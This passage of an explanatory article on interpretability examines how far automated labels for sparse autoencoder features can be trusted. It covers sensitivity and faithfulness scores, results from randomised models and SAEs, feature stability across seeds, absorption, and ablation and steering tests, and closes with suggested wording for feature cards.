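A label can score high even when its feature has low sensitivity. Suppose a feature labeled "watermelons" is active on only a third of sentences about watermelons. A detection test draws its active texts from that third, so the scorer accepts them all. Random inactive texts are easy to reject, so the label gets a perfect score.

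One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. If an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, it can activate fewer features by leaving the mathematics feature off whenever the algebra feature is on. Larger dictionaries have more narrow features like the algebra one, which may be why their sensitivity was lower. It averaged 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in those of about 65,000.

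About 6% of the high-scoring features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. This figure applies to fairly common and simple features, because Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of their initial 10,000, excluding any that were too rare or that often became inactive when the examples were shortened.

None of a card's usual fields would show that a feature has low sensitivity. A feature with low density might have a rare concept, or it might miss most instances of its concept. A site could add the sensitivity test result to its cards, since the test needs only one prompt per feature to write the texts. A note such as "active on some sentences about watermelons" would be accurate, though rewording the label would not make the feature more sensitive.

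### Input described, output left out

Most explainers work from activating texts, so their labels may reveal little about how a feature affects the model's output. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics". When they strengthened it and prompted the model with "An example for a bird is", the answer changed from a hummingbird to an American robin, and it stayed a robin at three different strengths. The feature had been active on "Racing Pigeon", so the label may describe the input well enough. But someone who expected more pigeons in the output would have been wrong, at least for this prompt.

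Puri and colleagues measure this with a faithfulness score. They set a feature to several strengths, let the model continue random texts, and have another model judge how often the continuations express the label. If R₀ is the share that do so with the feature switched off, and R is the highest share at any strength, then

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

The score is 0 if no strength increases the share. If the share rises from 10% to 28%, faithfulness is 0.18/0.90, or 0.20. Neuronpedia's labels for an SAE in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.21. Labels based on the tokens that a feature promotes reached 0.29, as expected of the output-based methods described earlier, but they were worse at describing what activates the feature.

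Low faithfulness has other possible causes. The score can't detect a feature that suppresses a concept, and nobody checked whether the continuations still made sense. On a card, a clear mismatch between the label and the promoted tokens is a good reason to treat the label as describing only the feature's input.

### Is the label wrong, or the feature?

DECODE left it to people to decide whether the label or the feature was at fault. FADE, the framework that Puri and colleagues developed, offers some automatic clues. Besides faithfulness and the purity score described earlier, it measures two things:

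- **Clarity** compares the feature's activations on texts written from the label with those on random natural texts.
- **Responsiveness** makes the same comparison for natural texts that do and don't express the label, according to a language model.

Both scores are |2 × AUC − 1|, so 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Different errors lower different scores, as four of their features illustrate:

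| Feature | Problem | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | The label is "belt", but the feature is for the expression "under someone's belt" | Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity |
| 1776 | The feature is active on "each" but also on many unrelated words | Lower clarity and purity |
| 7657 | The label gives the main meaning of a feature that has several | Low purity |
| 10647 | The label is too broad | Low responsiveness and purity |

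The "belt" feature shows why testing a label on natural texts isn't enough. The feature activates on the phrase "under his belt", which always contains the word "belt", so the label fits the texts that activate it. But a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, which won't activate the feature.

The scores don't fully separate the two kinds of fault. Low purity appears in three of the four rows, and it could come from a feature with no clear pattern or from a label that omits a second meaning. If the label omits a meaning, adding that meaning to the label would raise the score without changing the feature.

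Relabeling the same features and testing them again is a more decisive check, and Puri and colleagues did this with their own explainer prompts. Average clarity rose from 0.43 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.57 with theirs, responsiveness from 0.67 to 0.78, and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. Because the features were the same, the old labels must account for at least part of the shortfall. The gain might be smaller on a test other than FADE, which Puri and colleagues had used to refine their prompts.

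Choosing labels by one score is less effective. Among labelled neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 10% by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity.

Some faulty features can be spotted without such tests. Ronge and colleagues found a feature in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B whose label was about climate change and its impacts, yet it was active on 96.67% of all tokens. Its strongest activations may be about climate change, but no description of a topic can fit nearly every token in a corpus. A reader who checks the density field before relying on the label can see the problem.

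## Does an accurate label show that the model uses the concept?

No, an accurate label shows only that someone who reads it can predict when the feature is active. It takes other evidence to show that the model's output depends on the feature, or that a second training run would find the same feature.

Suppose a feature is labelled "names of languages". The label is accurate if the feature is active on "Turkish" and "Swahili" but not on "Turkey". The feature is stable if an SAE trained from different starting weights has a feature with nearly the same direction. The model's behaviour depends on the feature if switching it off changes what the model writes about languages. The usual label scores test only accuracy. Paulo and Belrose call such scoring "entirely correlational", because it never intervenes on the model.

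### Accurate labels for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, labelled features of models that had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Version | What the model contains |
|---|---|
| Trained | The ordinary weights |
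| Step 0 | The weights from before any training |
| Randomised | Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Randomised except embeddings | The same, but with the trained vectors that represent tokens |
| Control | The trained weights, but a new random vector each time a token appears |

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and was then given the fuzzing test with its own labels. For the largest model, the results for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, and only the control was near chance. The trained and random versions differed more for the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a single-layer model.

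The likely reason is that even a random network gives a token nearly the same vector each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that token. In the control, tokens have no consistent vectors. One step-0 feature was active on the token "trainers". Its label began "Nouns denoting people who train others", but its strongest examples included an advertisement for Asics shoes. The untrained model had no information about coaches or shoes, so the meaning in the label came from the explainer.

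Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores are insufficient evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and their own data suggest otherwise. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t

Here p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has about 2.1. In the random models, features with higher entropy generally had worse label scores. The trained model also had features with both high entropy and high scores, so a single description of each correctly covered many different words. The average score doesn't show this difference, but a card could show it by listing how many distinct tokens activate the feature.

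Another method separates trained and random models more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw activations, without an SAE. With trained weights, its average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 on three models, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights. In two of the random models, none of 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75, and in the third, 11 did. So random models don't pass every test, though this result doesn't make the label scores of SAE features more informative.

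*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, proposes making the comparison routine. Researchers would apply the same method to many randomised copies of a model and check how often a copy scores as well as the original. For example, if there were 19 copies and the original beat them all, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 20.

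### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They used three baselines, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

- **Frozen decoder:** each feature's direction is random and never changes.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
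- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which texts activate a feature are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each SAE, then used each label to classify 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 that didn't. Its classifications were right 87% of the time with the baseline's labels and 90% with the fully trained SAE's. One label from a baseline, "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines", reads like any other label on Neuronpedia.

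The close match comes from the soft-frozen version, and "random" is a misleading description of it. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that training favours, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room for a lot of learning. The stricter baselines did worse:

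| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. That is still surprisingly many, given that their activation patterns come largely from random weights.

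The causal editing test checks whether swapping feature values can change one fact and leave others alone. For example, it replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. A trained mask chooses which of the SAE's 73,728 features to swap, and with so many to choose from, it can find a combination that works even when the features are partly random. Success therefore shows that some combination of features works, but not that any one feature does what its label suggests.

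Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs". That seems right, because the baselines show that a good score rules out little, but they don't show that the fully trained features are meaningless.

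### Would another SAE have the same feature?

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which SAE training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds and matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

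Features without a partner had lower label scores on average, but some scored well. One, labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.865. Its nearest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters embedded in longer words. A reader of this feature's card could not tell that the other SAE lacked the feature.

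Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that all the SAEs in that release started from the same seed, so finding similar features in two of them is weaker evidence than finding them in SAEs that started from different seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability for each feature separately. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, took one as the reference, and checked each of its features against the other 95. If X of those SAEs contain a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7, the feature's reappearance rate is

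p = X / 95

A feature counts as stable if p is at least 0.95 and unstable if p is at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

The two groups' labels differ in wording. Among labels with detection scores above 0.7, "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable feature was labeled "the substring 'wr' at the start of words", while a stable one had a label describing "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 sorted 88 of 100 features correctly into the two groups using only their labels.

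The word "substring" in a label is a reason to check the feature's stability, but it doesn't establish that the feature is unstable, because there are far more stable features than unstable ones. The percentages imply that about 397 unstable and 740 stable features have "substring" in their labels, so only about 35% of the features with the word in these two groups are unstable.

Unstable features also mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing groups of stable features and groups of unstable features. They made the unstable groups four times as large because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

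However, unstable features aren't necessarily noise, since those in different SAEs covered much the same region of activation space. In artificial data with 20 features confined to a plane, SAEs found the plane repeatedly but not the individual features. A card may correctly describe an unstable feature even though another SAE would have divided the same region into different features.

Unlike label scores, feature stability distinguishes a trained model from one with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although labels could still get high detection scores.

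The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with reference versions trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the percentage of features that met Paulo and Belrose's standard for a shared feature:

| SAE design | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
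| ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |

Reconstruction was close to the reference with far less data, and label scores didn't consistently improve with more data. An SAE trained on less data could therefore have good labels for features that a longer run would replace. In one moderately similar pair of features, the smaller run's label was about cancer and other medical topics, and the reference's label was about mathematical expressions and code.

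Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. If so, the shares would probably be lower with different seeds.

### Accurate labels on an arbitrary boundary

A stable feature can still split a concept at an unexpected point. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied this with features for the first letters of words, where a program can check the answer.

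Splitting is the milder problem. One Gemma Scope SAE has a feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lower-case l. Both labels would be accurate, and a reader who saw both cards could easily combine them. But neither card would show whether the model treats the two cases separately or the SAE just had room for two features.

Absorption, as in the earlier example of the mathematics and algebra features, is harder to notice. In another SAE, feature 6510 was active on most tokens that start with S but not on " short". A different feature, 1085, was active there instead. Let s be the model's direction for "starts with S" and w its direction for the word "short". The SAE can represent the token in two ways:

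| Solution | Features active on " short" | Reconstruction | Number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | One with direction s, one with direction w | s + w | 2 |
| Absorption | One with direction s + w | s + w | 1 |

The penalty on activity favours the second solution. Chanin and colleagues proved this for a simple case and found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

They then checked whether the model got the first letter from feature 1085. This feature's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's did. But on " short" it was about five times as active as feature 6510 normally is, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching feature 1085 off sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had almost no effect if they first removed the "starts with S" part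 of its direction.

The labels "words starting with S" and "the word 'short'" accurately describe when these features are active, except that the first feature is not active on "short". Neither label shows that the second feature replaces the first on that word. Which words the first feature misses depends on which words have their own features, so an SAE of another size might leave out a different word. An expert using DECODE found a similar case with the "sta" and "state" features.

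Label scores don't reliably reveal splitting or absorption. The training method in *C²R* reduced both but left the average label score about the same.

### Switching features off and turning them up

To find out whether the model depends on a feature, researchers change its value and watch the output. Ablation sets the value to zero or to its average. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. If f is the feature's value and d its direction, the two changes to an activation x are

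ablation: x − f d

steering: x + c d

where c sets the strength. Observation can't replace these tests. Imagine a model with two internal numbers that are always equal, and an output that depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does nothing.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that evidence from ordinary prompts generally can't determine the effect of an intervention that moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary on those prompts. The argument also applies to label scores, which come from the same kind of evidence.

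Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, which gave " Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked features by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's answers on such questions. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so the 23rd feature had been making the right answer less likely. They picked this example afterwards for its contrast, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

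Their wider results cover four models. For small changes, the effect of an edit Δ on an output F is approximately

effect ≈ Δ · ∇F

where ∇F measures how quickly the output changes with each activation. This estimate predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases with any effect. Predictions from observed associations were right in only 17% to 35%. That sounds worse than tossing a coin, but a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and the method often made one because it looked only at the last token.

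Easily described features aren't necessarily good for steering either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and ranked them by average label score and by how well their features steered a model. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the two rankings agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs of SAEs. When the researchers kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions, the correlation fell to about zero. These comparisons are between whole SAEs, so they don't show how label quality relates to steering across individual features.

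If ablating a feature changes the output, the model depended on that feature's contribution for those prompts, but the label may not name the part that mattered. For feature 1085, the effect came from the first letter, but the label would mention only "short". If the output doesn't change, other features may have compensated. Guo and colleagues note that an intervention effect doesn't show that a feature is necessary, sufficient or the only mechanism behind a behaviour.

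Steering has a different weakness, because forcing a feature well above its normal range can change the output in ways that never occur in ordinary use. The *Case Study* of SAE features on the website Mechanistic Validity notes that researchers often steer at five to ten times a feature's typical activation. At the upper end, the text may become repetitive or incoherent. Steering therefore shows that a direction can influence the model, but not that the model normally uses it.

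Few studies check for side effects. Someone who switches off a "deception" feature should also measure the model's fiction, sarcasm and fluency. If they measured only deception, a general decline would look like a specific effect. Mechanistic Validity grades most features "Proposed", its lowest level, and the best-supported ones close to "Causally suggestive". These grades are judgments about the literature as a whole, so a card with its own test results could justify a higher grade.

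### What a card can say

The wording below is for the "names of languages" feature, with invented results:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A label with no test | "GPT-4o mini described this feature as 'names of languages'." |
| Accurate predictions on new text, including near misses | "In text from the Pile, this feature is usually active on names of languages and inactive on names of countries." |
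| A comparison with randomised models | "None of 19 randomised copies of the model had a feature that matched this label as well." |
| Repeated SAE training | "Of 95 SAEs trained from other seeds, 91 have a feature with a similar direction (cosine at least 0.7)." |
| Steering | "At five times its highest recorded value, this feature made the model mention languages in 40 of 50 texts." |
| Ablation with a control | "On 200 questions about languages, switching this feature off lowered the probability of the right answer by 6 points on average. A control feature lowered it by 0.5." |

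Passing one of these tests doesn't imply passing another, because a feature can strongly affect the output and still appear in only one SAE. A card should therefore state each result separately and leave out the line for any test nobody has run.

"The model uses the concept of languages" is a stronger claim than any in the table. To support it better, a researcher would have to switch off the related features that may have absorbed part of the concept, and show that the model gets worse at answering questions about languages but not similar questions about countries. Even then, it would be safer to write "On these questions, the model's answers depend partly on a group of features that are mostly active on names of languages."
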